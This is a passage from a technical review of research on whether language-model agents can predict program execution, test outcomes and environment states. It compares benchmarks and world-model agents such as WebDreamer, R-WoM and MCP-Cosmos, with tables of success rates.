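The program reads a string *S* one character at a time. After each character it replaces *a* and *b* with new values computed from the old ones, then adds the new *b* to the total. If *S* is 00110, the loop runs five times:

| Character | a | b | total |
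|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. If a model makes an error in the second row, the error usually carries through to the end. If *S* is "01" repeated 501 times, the loop runs 1,002 times and the program prints 251,502. A model can work through every pass, or it can use the fact that the *k*-th "01" adds 2*k* to the total, which makes the answer 501 × 502.

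CRUXEval, published in 2024, was for some time the standard test of this skill. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. For each one, the model must predict either the output for a given input or an input that would produce a given output. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the functions were chosen to be simple enough for an undergraduate programmer to work out mentally.

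Researchers at Meta then tried to teach models the skill directly. *CWM* (2025) describes the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model trained partly on records of Python programs running and of agents acting in sandboxed computers. Chen and colleagues recount an experiment with a smaller version, in which adding the Python records to the training data raised accuracy on CRUXEval's output questions from 44.6% to 73.9%.

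Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, from October 2026, uses longer programs, mostly solutions to hard programming-contest problems. It has 400 cases, each with a short run and a long run of the same program. It also asks for the values of certain variables at a point in the long run, either partway through a loop or just after it. In the example above, one question asks for the values after 501 passes, when the total is 63,250 and *b* is 500. The models had to answer without running anything.

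| Model and setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

Reasoning at length before answering made the largest difference. An agent that makes a prediction in half a sentence before its next tool call may therefore perform closer to the bottom row than to the top one.

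Long runs were harder for every model in the table. Across the four settings with high reasoning, switching from the short to the long input of the same Python program turned 339 right answers wrong and only 26 wrong answers right. Chen and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, since a longer input also changes which branches the program takes and how large its numbers become. The values after the loop were harder to predict than the final output, even though the output comes later in the run. The questions about the loop ask for several values at once, and a shortcut that gives the total may not give the others.

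The models got almost every question wrong about one piece of real library code, a routine from the Python package NetworkX that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the other settings, including GPT-5.6 Sol with minimal reasoning, answered none correctly. Because this is only one routine, the result doesn't show how well the models predict library code in general. Complicated branching alone doesn't seem to explain the failures, because Chen and colleagues found no consistent link between the amount of branching in a program and errors.

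In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), researchers changed the inputs of CRUXEval's functions and rewrote the functions without altering what they do. Most models did slightly worse on the altered versions, and GPT-5.2 did substantially worse. Accuracy was also much lower when the right answer was an error rather than a value. Prompts that drew attention to possible errors helped most models but made GPT-5.2 worse on the original questions. Difficulty predicting errors matters for an agent because whether a command will fail is often what it most needs to know.

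An agent may also just need to know whether a command will finish. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) reviews work showing that language models come close to specialised tools at judging whether a program ever stops, though they often can't produce a valid proof.

Commands that stop and wait are a more everyday problem for an agent. *RECEIPT* (2026) tested whether models could spot them in advance from the command and its help text. Given one command that waits and one that finishes, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model would rank the waiting one as riskier about 90% of the time if it waits on a pipe, which carries data between programs, but only 72% of the time if it waits at a terminal. Both figures are rough because the test set contained only 14 pipe waits and 32 terminal waits.

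### Judging a patch without running it

Coding agents usually need to predict whether a change will pass a project's tests, and a project is far larger than a contest program. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, gave an agent two patches for the same bug and asked whether both would produce the same test results. The agent could search and read the project's files but not run the code.

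One experiment compared free reasoning with a template that made the agent state what each patch changes and trace each test through the code before concluding. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs of patches, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 78% of the time when reasoning freely and 89% with the template. Random guessing would score 50%. The agent took 2.8 times as many steps with the template.

One of the pairs comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Both patches are meant to print a year as two digits, and one calls `format` to do so. Reasoning freely, the model assumed that this was Python's built-in function and concluded that both patches would print 76 for the year 476. But the Django file defines its own `format`, which expects a date and crashes when it receives a number. The template led the agent to look up the definition, and a single text search exposed the mistake.

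Most of the template's benefit came from equivalent pairs, where accuracy rose from 78% to 93%. On pairs with different test results, accuracy rose only from 79% to 83%, so the agent still missed about one in six real differences. These errors matter most to someone deciding whether to skip the tests.

In a second experiment, Ugare and Chandra compared 200 patches written by an agent, half of them correct, with the official fix for the same bug. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 93% accuracy with the template, compared with 86% for a single query without access to the project and 73% for a simple measure of text similarity. The agent's remaining errors included not following code paths to the end, guessing the behaviour of outside libraries from function names, and dismissing differences it had noticed as unimportant.

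This is the most encouraging result on predicting test outcomes in real projects, but it doesn't carry over directly to an agent checking its own work. The model could see the official fix, whereas an agent repairing a new bug has nothing to compare its patch with. It also made dozens of real observations of the project's files before answering. Its success is evidence that careful reading can substitute for running the tests, but not that a model can predict their results from memory.

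### From a right answer to a right action

These scores don't measure whether an agent would rely on its prediction. If a model always runs the program, its wrong predictions do no harm, even if it mispredicts 23% of long runs. But a model that never runs anything will act on a false result about once in fourteen programs, even with 93% accuracy. *Codoku* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks as an agent that was free to run code. For such an agent, the model's accuracy at predicting results matters only when the agent decides not to run the code.

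The scores can't serve as *p* for an agent's next step either, because benchmark designers pick difficult cases and much of an agent's work is easy, such as printing a file it has just written.

Models that predict outcomes better do not reliably act better. Adding the Python records raised the smaller Code World Model's CRUXEval score by 29 points, but its success rate at fixing real bugs barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (2026) reports a test on 14 unfamiliar Korean-language phone apps. There, ranking an agent's candidate actions with the help of predicted screens worked worse than ranking them by the agent's own confidence.

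In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to predict outcomes also helps it act. They trained one copy of a small Qwen model to predict the true next observation in ALFWorld, and trained another copy on wrong answers, which were real observations from other steps. The first copy predicted 57% of outcomes correctly and the second 27%, compared with 46% for the untrained model. When the agents chose from a list of allowed actions, the first copy succeeded 37% of the time and the second 35%, compared with 11% for the untrained model. When they had to write actions without a list, the second copy did better, succeeding 15% of the time compared with 9% for the first.

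Even a copy trained with random rewards improved a great deal. All the trained copies weighed more alternatives before acting and spent less time stuck in loops, which may account for much of the gain. These results cast some doubt on the Qwen team's view that their agents improved because they had learned to predict outcomes, though Che and colleagues used a much smaller model and simpler environments.

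In another reported case, a wrong prediction did no damage. An agent trained on the wrong answers had to heat an apple and was holding it in front of an open microwave with an egg inside. It reasoned that the microwave would not work because there was no apple in it, and considered using the stove, but it tried the microwave anyway and heated the apple.

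## Agents compared with and without imagined outcomes

Two early controlled comparisons of web agents with and without predicted outcomes date from 2024. The models they tested are now outdated, but later studies have repeated the method with stronger models.

### How WebDreamer chooses an action

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent, which picks each action from the current page without predicting outcomes. Before WebDreamer predicts and scores outcomes, a language model looks at a screenshot of the page and proposes several actions. In another query, the model drops those that are very unlikely to help, though it is prompted to keep any that might be useful later.

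In one example from a shopping site, WebDreamer chooses among clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. It predicts the outcome of each action in words, scores the predictions and clicks "Electronics", which has the highest average score (0.8). It then reads the real page and repeats the process.

GPT-4o does the scoring, and its prompt includes a warning that the predictions may not match the real site. This warning can help it reject implausible predictions, but not plausible ones that are false.

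Gu and colleagues used three benchmarks. VisualWebArena has copies of a classified-ads site, a shop and a forum, with tasks that involve images. Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live use live websites, which an agent can't reset, so they could run search with real actions only on VisualWebArena.

| Agent | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
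| Reactive | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o predicts | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-72B predicts | 21.0% | 31.0% | 18.3% |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B predicts | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B predicts | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Search with real actions | 26.2% | – | – |

On VisualWebArena, the reactive agent completed 41 tasks, WebDreamer with GPT-4o completed 55, and the searching agent completed 61. (Another table in the paper gives WebDreamer's success rate as 23.2%, a difference of one task.) Imagining outcomes therefore added 14 tasks, compared with 20 for real exploration. The gap on any one benchmark could be partly luck, but across all three benchmarks WebDreamer completed 118 of 437 tasks and the reactive agent 88, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

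WebDreamer's gain over the reactive agent depended on which model predicted the outcomes. With Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, WebDreamer completed one task fewer than the reactive agent on VisualWebArena, even though GPT-4o still did the scoring. With the same predictor, it completed five more tasks than the reactive agent on Online-Mind2Web. With Qwen2-VL-72B, which is about ten times larger, it did better than the reactive agent on two benchmarks and slightly worse on the third.

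Training made more difference than model size. Gu and colleagues used a program to click, type and hover at random on websites, and a language model to describe how each page changed. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 3.1 million of these examples to produce Dreamer-7B, which came close to GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

Good predictors were hard to tell from bad ones in advance. In a test by Gu and colleagues, a predictor passes a decision point if its predictions lead the right action to score at least as high as every wrong one. GPT-4o and the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B both passed 80.85% of 141 decision points, yet the agents using them differed by 15 tasks on VisualWebArena. Counting ties as passes may hide part of the difference, because a tie doesn't help an agent choose.

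### Looking more than one step ahead

WebDreamer can also simulate a second and third action before it takes a real one. On Online-Mind2Web, it beat the reactive agent whether it simulated one, two or three steps, but its advantage was smaller with two or three steps than with one.

To simulate a second step, the model has to propose an action on a page that it has only predicted. Gu and colleagues found that it tended to propose whatever would advance the task, even if the predicted page didn't offer that action. For example, an agent looking for a disk might predict one page for "Electronics" and another for "Office Products". If it then imagines clicking a link to disks on both pages, both plans seem to reach the goal, and the agent can no longer tell from the scores which first click is better.

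This problem can arise even when the predicted page is accurate, because the imagined action relies on a false precondition. A more accurate page predictor would not fix it unless the model also checked each imagined action against the page. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) simulated only one step ahead, citing earlier evidence that this was effective and efficient.

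Mei and colleagues later varied the horizon from one to four steps on WebArena and OSWorld. WebDreamer's performance improved at first, then levelled off and declined beyond two steps. Their own system, R-WoM, which gives the predictor passages from software tutorials, improved up to three steps. The useful horizon therefore seems to depend partly on how much information the predictor has about the software.

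### The WMA agent

Chae and colleagues' world-model-augmented (WMA) agent chooses among sampled actions much as WebDreamer does, predicting one step ahead. The main difference is its predictor, a small model (Llama-3.1-8B) that they trained on recorded steps from the benchmark's own sites.

A WebArena page is about 4,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and most of it stays the same after a click. Chae and colleagues therefore trained the predictor to describe only the changes. To prepare the training examples, they used a program to match the elements of the old and new pages and list those that had been added, deleted or updated. A language model then turned each list into a short description.

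On WebArena's 812 tasks, selecting actions this way raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.8% to 16.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 9.4% to 13.5%. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 11.6% to 22.3% on the map site but only from 18.8% to 19.3% on the shopping site. Chae and colleagues suggest that the shopping site's search results vary too much for the predictor to learn. Search results were also the main source of error in the WebShop simulations described earlier.

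Chae and colleagues added their method to an existing GPT-3.5 Turbo agent and tested it on Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks. The success rate rose by 10.1 percentage points on new tasks from familiar websites, but only 2.3 points on unfamiliar websites and 0.6 points on unfamiliar subject areas.

These WebArena scores were low even for 2024. Chae and colleagues list two GPT-4 agents that scored about 35% without simulating outcomes. One followed procedures written by people, and the other reused routines it had learned from earlier tasks. Both could take up to 30 actions per task, while the WMA agent could take only five. *WebOperator* (2025) reports 47.7% for a plain GPT-4o agent on a selection of 155 WebArena tasks. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the WMA agent's baseline was far from the best GPT-4o could do.

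### When predictions make the agent worse

Chae and colleagues also removed parts of the WMA agent one at a time and ran each version on 200 WebArena tasks, using GPT-4o-mini to propose the actions.

| Version | Shop (50 tasks) | GitLab (50) | Map (100) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 32% | 14% | 21% | 22.0% |
| No predicted states | 28% | 6% | 19% | 18.0% |
| Untrained predictor (GPT-4o-mini) | 30% | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
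| Predictor trained to write whole pages | 22% | 6% | 15% | 14.5% |

The version without predicted states still proposed and scored several actions, but its scorer received only the current page and the action. This version did better than the one that predicted whole pages. So an agent can do worse with poor predictions than with none, presumably because the scorer relies on false descriptions.

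Those two versions differ by only seven tasks (36 against 29), which could be due to chance. WebDreamer gives the general point some support, since an untrained 7B predictor also failed to help there on two of three benchmarks.

The experiment doesn't settle which format is best for predictions, because a small model may struggle to write 4,000 tokens correctly. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, reports that Gu and colleagues found descriptions of changes about as useful as full page code at short horizons. Over longer horizons, the descriptions lost accuracy fastest. This is plausible, since a short description may leave out a button needed for the next imagined step.

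### Stronger models and tutorials

Mei and colleagues' experiments are the best available evidence on whether simulation still helps stronger agents. The experiments compared four agents: a plain one, one that reads retrieved tutorials before acting, WebDreamer, and R-WoM. R-WoM gives the tutorials to both the predictor and the scorer. It also writes each multi-step rollout in a single pass and ranks the candidate actions against one another instead of scoring each one separately.

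The table shows success rates on OSWorld. Some tasks had no published tutorials, so Mei and colleagues had a model write about 1,300 tutorials from recordings of other tasks.

| Agent | Published tutorials: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | No published tutorials: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29.4% | 48.2% | 59.1% | 32.3% | 35.8% | 45.8% |
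| Plain with tutorials | 27.8% | 50.8% | 60.4% | 33.4% | 36.9% | 46.1% |
| WebDreamer | 31.2% | 49.7% | 62.1% | 30.9% | 34.4% | 46.4% |
| R-WoM | 39.1% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 35.7% | 39.3% | 49.3% |

Simulating outcomes from the model's general knowledge made little difference. WebDreamer gained one to three points on tasks with published tutorials. Repeated runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet varied by about as much. On the other tasks, WebDreamer lost about 1.4 points with two models and gained half a point with the third.

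R-WoM gained 8 to 10 points over the plain agent on tasks with published tutorials, and the gain was almost as large with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tutorials had a much smaller effect when the agent read them directly. This suggests that a strong agent can still benefit from simulation if the predictor is given information about the software.

Part of R-WoM's advantage comes from its ranking method. When Mei and colleagues replaced the ranking with WebDreamer's scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, success with Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 39.1% to 36.5%, still about five points above WebDreamer. Increasing the number of candidates from three to five lowered success slightly with two models and raised it by 0.6 points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The optimizer's curse may offset the benefit of having more candidates.

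The results for tasks without published tutorials need replication because independent runs would rarely produce such regular differences in scores. R-WoM beats the plain agent by exactly 3.46 points with all three models, and Claude 4 Sonnet scores exactly 3.57 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with every agent.

WebArena results, available for older models, are less favourable to simulation. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the plain agent scored 28.9%, WebDreamer 31.9%, the plain agent with tutorials 32.8% and R-WoM 34.6%. Adding tutorials without simulation therefore gave most of R-WoM's gain over the plain agent.

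### Planning every tool call in advance

WebDreamer and R-WoM return to the real environment after each action. In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) tested agents that first planned a whole series of tool calls using simulated responses, then ran the calls on the real tools. The agents used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The design allows agents to revise the plan after a failure, but Ganapavarapu and Patel left revision out of the experiment because of its cost.

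This is close to open-loop planning. If the second call needs an identifier that the first one returns, the simulator has to make one up, and the finished plan may contain it.

Ganapavarapu and Patel tested two planners, gpt-oss-120b and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 24 tasks from an existing benchmark, each involving two or three services. They ran each planner with three simulators. A language model scored how well each agent completed the task and chose its tools. The ranges below cover the three simulators.

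| Planner and method | Task completion | Tool selection | Real calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, reactive | 41.7 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, simulated plan | 38.2–39.3 | 42.8–59.5 | 2.3–2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, simulated tree search | 29.1–41.9 | 41.0–60.3 | 1.5–2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reactive | 66.7 | 58.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulated plan | 48.8–50.4 | 61.5–65.3 | 6.9–7.9 |
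| Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulated tree search | 39.5–42.0 | 36.5–43.4 | 1.1–1.9 |

With the weaker planner, simulation improved the choice of tools but had little effect on task completion in most settings. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it lowered task completion by at least 16 points. The tree-search agents also scored about 33 on how well real tool output supported the claims in their final answers, compared with 66.9 for the reactive agent.

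Planning in advance could hurt the stronger model more because, as a reactive agent, it made about 30 real tool calls per task and could change course after each result. The planning agents made fewer than eight and couldn't revise their plans. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the harm came from false predictions and how much from ignoring real results during execution.

The scores for Claude's simulated plans may not cover all 24 tasks, because the paper's token totals for those plans correspond to only 8 to 11. The totals for tree search correspond to all 24, and the loss was larger there.

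Ganapavarapu and Patel argue that the benchmark scores agents on finishing the task but doesn't penalize wasted calls, which take time and money. They added a measure called Execution Quality, the average of an agent's rate of successful calls and a score for making few calls. When it made up a quarter of the overall score, Claude's reactive agent fell from first place to second-last.

Wasted calls are a problem, but an agent can also score well on Execution Quality by giving up early. The agent that made the fewest calls, 1.1 per task, scored a perfect 100 for Execution Quality but only 39.9 for task completion. Every simulating agent also had a call success rate of 100%, possibly because the published algorithm leaves failed calls out of the record.

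### Facts from earlier attempts

An agent can also collect the missing information itself. *WebATLAS* (2025) describes a web agent that looks up the result of a candidate action in a map of the site instead of predicting it from general knowledge. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Luyten and colleagues, 2025), an agent records short facts after each attempt at a task and uses them to improve its simulations.

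One test is a game on a 4×4 grid with hidden holes, where falling into a hole ends the attempt. After a fall, the agent might record "(1,0) is a hole". The system then replays the attempt and keeps the fact only if it makes the model's predictions more accurate. On later attempts, the model uses the stored facts to propose moves, simulate up to three steps ahead and estimate how good each outcome is. In one run, a plain ReAct agent with no memory of earlier attempts kept falling into the same holes and never reached the goal in 83 attempts.

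Holt and colleagues also gave the facts to a ReAct agent that didn't simulate, to separate the effect of the facts from that of simulation. The table shows the results on 134 ALFWorld tasks. Each agent had 300 steps per task and could repeat the task after finishing it, so faster solutions earned more reward.

| Agent | Average reward | Tasks solved at least once | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
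| ReAct | 5.0 | 100% | 35,530 |
| ReAct with facts | 8.5 | 98.5% | 74,419 |
| Facts and simulation | 10.4 | 91.8% | 827,931 |

The facts alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement in reward. Simulation added the rest, but it used eleven times as many tokens and made the agent less reliable. The simulating agent earned no reward on 11 tasks that plain ReAct could solve. On one of them, the agent with facts alone earned a reward of 28. These are single runs, so the result for any one task may be luck. Still, simulation helped the agent find short solutions to many tasks but left it unable to solve some others, a trade-off that isn't visible in the average.

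### Whether extra computation explains the gains

An agent that simulates outcomes also makes more calls to a language model and compares several actions before choosing one. Either difference could improve its performance even if its predictions were useless.

Gu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o score WebDreamer's candidate actions directly, without simulated outcomes. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, this version scored slightly above the reactive agent but well below the full system. They conclude that simulation is crucial. However, the full system completed only about eight more of the 114 shopping tasks than the reactive agent, and such a small difference makes it hard to measure what each part contributed.

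Chae and colleagues' 200-task experiment suggests the opposite. They don't report how an agent that takes its first choice did on those tasks, but its results on each site as a whole, weighted to match the sample, suggest about 11%. The sampled tasks were probably a little easier than average, since the same calculation estimates 18% for the full system, which actually scored 22%. An agent that scored several candidates without predicting their outcomes reached 18%. By this rough estimate, comparing candidates contributed at least as much as predicting their outcomes.

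None of the three web-agent comparisons gave the plain agent as many tokens as the simulating agent. If it had as many, the plain agent might have made similar gains, for example by reasoning for longer.

Holt and colleagues varied the search budget in the game with hidden holes by running Tree of Thoughts, a method that searches through imagined sequences of moves, at depths from one to five. Token use rose from 515 to 4,945 per action, while the score stayed between −51 and −62. An agent with stored facts and no search scored 2.3 using 1,162 tokens, and one with stored facts and two-step simulation scored 8.0 using 3,999. The margins of error are too wide to rank those two agents. But more search clearly didn't help the Tree of Thoughts agent, which had no way of knowing where the holes were.

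R-WoM's results also show that more computation doesn't guarantee better decisions. On OSWorld with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, WebDreamer used about seven times as many tokens as the plain agent. R-WoM used a little over twice as many as the plain agent, yet scored higher than WebDreamer.

Mei and colleagues then tried a version of R-WoM that simulates only when the agent proposes several different actions. They prompted the agent to propose several when it was stuck or its earlier actions had failed, and otherwise to propose just one. This cut simulator use by more than 80%. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent succeeded on 66.4% of tasks, compared with 67.8% for full simulation and 59.1% for the plain agent, and it used about 9% more tokens than the plain agent.

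## What agents do when they are given an accurate simulator

An agent that plans by simulation can fail because its predictions are wrong or because it uses correct ones badly. The web experiments can't fully separate these causes, since every predictor in them made mistakes. Qian and colleagues removed prediction error from four interactive tasks by using a copy of the real environment as the simulator. Most of the models tested still did worse with access to the simulator than without it.

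### The experiment

The nine models can all read images and came from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a gift without falling into a hole. In Navigation, it finds and approaches an object in a three-dimensional indoor scene. In PrimitiveSkill, it controls a robot arm that picks up, places and pushes objects. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto target squares, and one bad push against a wall can make the puzzle unsolvable.

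On each turn, the agent could send up to three actions to either the real environment or the copy. The copy carried them out and returned up to three images of the result, without changing the real environment. Episodes lasted at most 15 turns, and in the published procedure a simulation uses up a turn just as a real action does.

Qian and colleagues also used four sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures, such as whether a chair has moved left or right between two photographs. Because a photograph has no environment to copy, the video generator Wan2.1 produced images from the agent's written request. Those images can be wrong, so only the interactive tasks test how agents use accurate predictions.

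The table shows how often each model used the simulator at least once when doing so was optional, and each model's success rate on the interactive tasks in all three conditions.

| Model | Consulted it, interactive tasks | Consulted it, picture questions | Success, simulator hidden | Optional | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 9.7% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 0.2% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
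| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 0.9% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 0.0% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 36.8% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.1% | 36.4% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 0.5% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.2% | 0.6% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1% | 1.2% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

### Optional access

Five models used the simulator, a video generator, on fewer than 1% of the picture questions. That may have been sensible, because having it available changed average accuracy by no more than about a point. On the interactive tasks, where the simulator was exact, every model used it more often. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every episode, and its score fell by eight points, the most of any model.

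Only the two GPT-5 models did better with access to the simulator, and their gains were small. GPT-5 solved 57 of 64 FrozenLake episodes with access and 49 without, and its Sokoban successes rose from 4 to 9 out of 64. But it solved nine fewer Navigation episodes, and its net gain across all 684 episodes was about six. GPT-5-mini gained about 14 episodes, mostly on the robot-arm tasks.

Qian and colleagues report that agents misused predicted outcomes about 15% of the time, but they don't define this figure. It is close to the share of interactive episodes that a model solved without access to the simulator but failed with access, which works out to 14% across the nine models. In another 11%, the model failed without access and succeeded with it.

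If the 15% does come from that comparison, it isn't really a rate of misuse. Qwen2.5-VL-72B consulted the simulator in one of 300 Navigation episodes, yet 46 of its failures became successes and 47 successes became failures. Nearly all of those changes must have another cause, such as the longer prompt that described the simulator. The net loss across all models is probably not just chance, since six of the nine lost about four to eight points, but it could still come partly from the longer prompt.

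### Compulsory use

All nine agents did worse when the prompt required them to simulate before acting than when the simulator was hidden. Qian and colleagues conclude that forcing agents to use the simulator amplifies the weaknesses they already show when its use is optional.

The turn limit explains part of the drop. GPT-4o-mini spent about 12 of its 14 turns per episode on simulations, which left roughly two for real actions, compared with nine when the simulator was hidden. Two actions are hardly enough to cross a room, however well the model understands the images. The limit also makes it harder to interpret the finding that episodes with more simulator calls succeeded less often, because extra calls use up turns. Agents may also make more calls when a task is hard.

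But running out of turns can't be the whole explanation. With the robot arm, GPT-5 took more real turns when simulation was compulsory than without it (9.6 versus 6.9), yet its success rate fell from 19% to 9%. On FrozenLake, it reached 91% with compulsory simulation, its best result in any condition. Previewing moves helps more there because a short path across a grid is easy to check in a simulator and one mistake ends the episode.

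### What to simulate, how to read it and how to act on it

To find out why access to the simulator helped or hurt, Qian and colleagues read 60 cases and listed the reasons. GPT-4o then compared each model's runs with and without the simulator and chose a main reason for the difference. It agreed with the human choice in 49 of the 60 cases, but the list came from those same cases. The counts are less useful than the categories, partly because GPT-4o had to give a reason for every changed outcome, including the many that had nothing to do with simulation.

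The failures fall into three groups: choosing what to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it. The situations in the three cases below come from the agents' prompts, but the mistakes are invented.

An agent has to work out which way a chair moved between two photographs. It guesses left and asks a video generator to show the chair moving left, to see whether the result resembles the second photograph. The generator produces a convincing video, and the agent takes this as confirmation. A video of the chair moving right might have looked just as convincing, but the agent never requested one. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possible answers and choosing the one that best matches the evidence.

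A robot-arm agent knows the positions of two cubes but not which one is red. It simulates picking up one of them. The simulation correctly shows the arm lifting the green cube, but the gripper covers most of it and the agent mistakes it for the red one. The agent then moves the wrong cube in the real workspace.

A FrozenLake agent starts in the top-left corner, with a hole one square to its right and the gift two squares right and one down. It simulates moving down, right and right, and the images show it reaching the gift. It then simulates the same moves again instead of making them, simulates a longer route, and keeps simulating until it runs out of turns. Loops and excessive planning of this kind were prominent failures on interactive tasks. On the picture questions, the main problems were vague requests and misread images.

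### Other explanations for the failures

The prompts described the exact simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", so an agent that gave little weight to a correct result was arguably following instructions. Qian and colleagues also tried a simpler prompt that favoured simulation. With the robot arm, GPT-4o's use of the simulator rose only from 12.9% to 13.7%, and GPT-5's fell slightly. This suggests that the wording wasn't the main reason for low use, but the reported results don't show whether agents would have relied more on the output if the prompt had called it exact.

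The agents may also have struggled with the extra images. When a language model turned the images into written descriptions, GPT-5's success rate on FrozenLake rose by one point and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by two, or about one more successful episode each. But GPT-5's accuracy on one set of questions about pictures fell by eight points, presumably because the descriptions left out spatial details.

In another test, GPT-5 had no simulator but had to write down what it expected before each action. Its FrozenLake success rate rose from 77% to 82%, compared with 89% when it could consult the simulator. Some of the apparent benefit of simulation may come simply from having to think about the consequences, though the increase amounts to only a few episodes.

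Qian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 531 successful runs. The model then used the simulator more often and improved slightly on FrozenLake, by three points, but its score fell by one point on a question set outside the training data.

### Learning the form of foresight

An agent can also learn to write forecasts without getting better at predicting outcomes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, call this the format-capability gap. They fine-tuned a small language model on runs with a written forecast before each action, then applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. The model wrote forecasts in the right format, but their content was often unfounded or misleading.

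As a remedy, they propose starting earlier and training in three stages. The first, mid-training, comes between a model's general training and its training on particular tasks. They took 200 billion tokens of recorded agent runs and had a larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, insert forecasts at random points in some of them. DeepSeek had access to the rest of each run, but they prompted it not to mention facts the agent had not yet found. Each forecast contained a plan, an account of what was still missing and an estimate of the chance of success.

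The second stage is fine-tuning on about 4,000 search runs and 2,000 mathematics runs, which teaches the model to write such a forecast before it acts. In the third, reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers, forecast keywords that turn up later in the run, and realistic confidence. If the model states a confidence *q*, its reward for that part is

*I* − (*q* − *I*)²,

where *I* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A confidence of 95% earns 0.9975 when the answer is right and −0.9025 when it is wrong. A confidence of 60% earns 0.84 or −0.36. The average reward is highest when *q* equals the true chance of success. This matters because the method also reinforces actions that come with high stated confidence, which would otherwise encourage the model to exaggerate.

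Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model with two billion parameters. The search score below is an average over seven sets of factual questions, and the mathematics score is the average success rate over 30 attempts at problems from AIME, an American school competition. All five versions were trained with some form of reinforcement learning.

| Training | Search | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
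| No forecasts | 46.1 | 28.0 |
| Forecasts in fine-tuning only | 47.0 | 28.0 |
| Forecasts in mid-training only | 45.2 | 27.8 |
| Forecasts in both, ordinary rewards | 49.1 | 28.4 |
| All three stages | 50.6 | 29.5 |

In these final scores, forecasts in mid-training helped only if the model also learned to write them in fine-tuning. Before reinforcement learning, forecasts in mid-training raised the search average from 37.4 to 41.8 when fine-tuning also included them, and from 38.2 to 39.9 when it did not. The full method's lead in mathematics is small. A competing method that also trains models to predict scored 28.6 in mathematics and 48.4 in search.

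These scores measure final answers, so they are only indirect evidence that the forecasts improved. Many of the forecasts also contain little information about what a tool will return. In one training example, the agent has to find the birth year of the clown who founded the Litsedei theatre company with Vladimir Olshansky. Its forecast, given with 95% confidence, is a plan to find the co-founder's name and then look up the year. The plan would be much the same whatever the search returned. The forecast's keywords include "Litsedei" and "theatre", which are already in the question, so a model might earn some of the keyword reward without predicting anything.

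*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) instead keeps the world model separate from the agent and, during training, values each predicted change by its effect on success at the task.

### From games and images to web and coding tools

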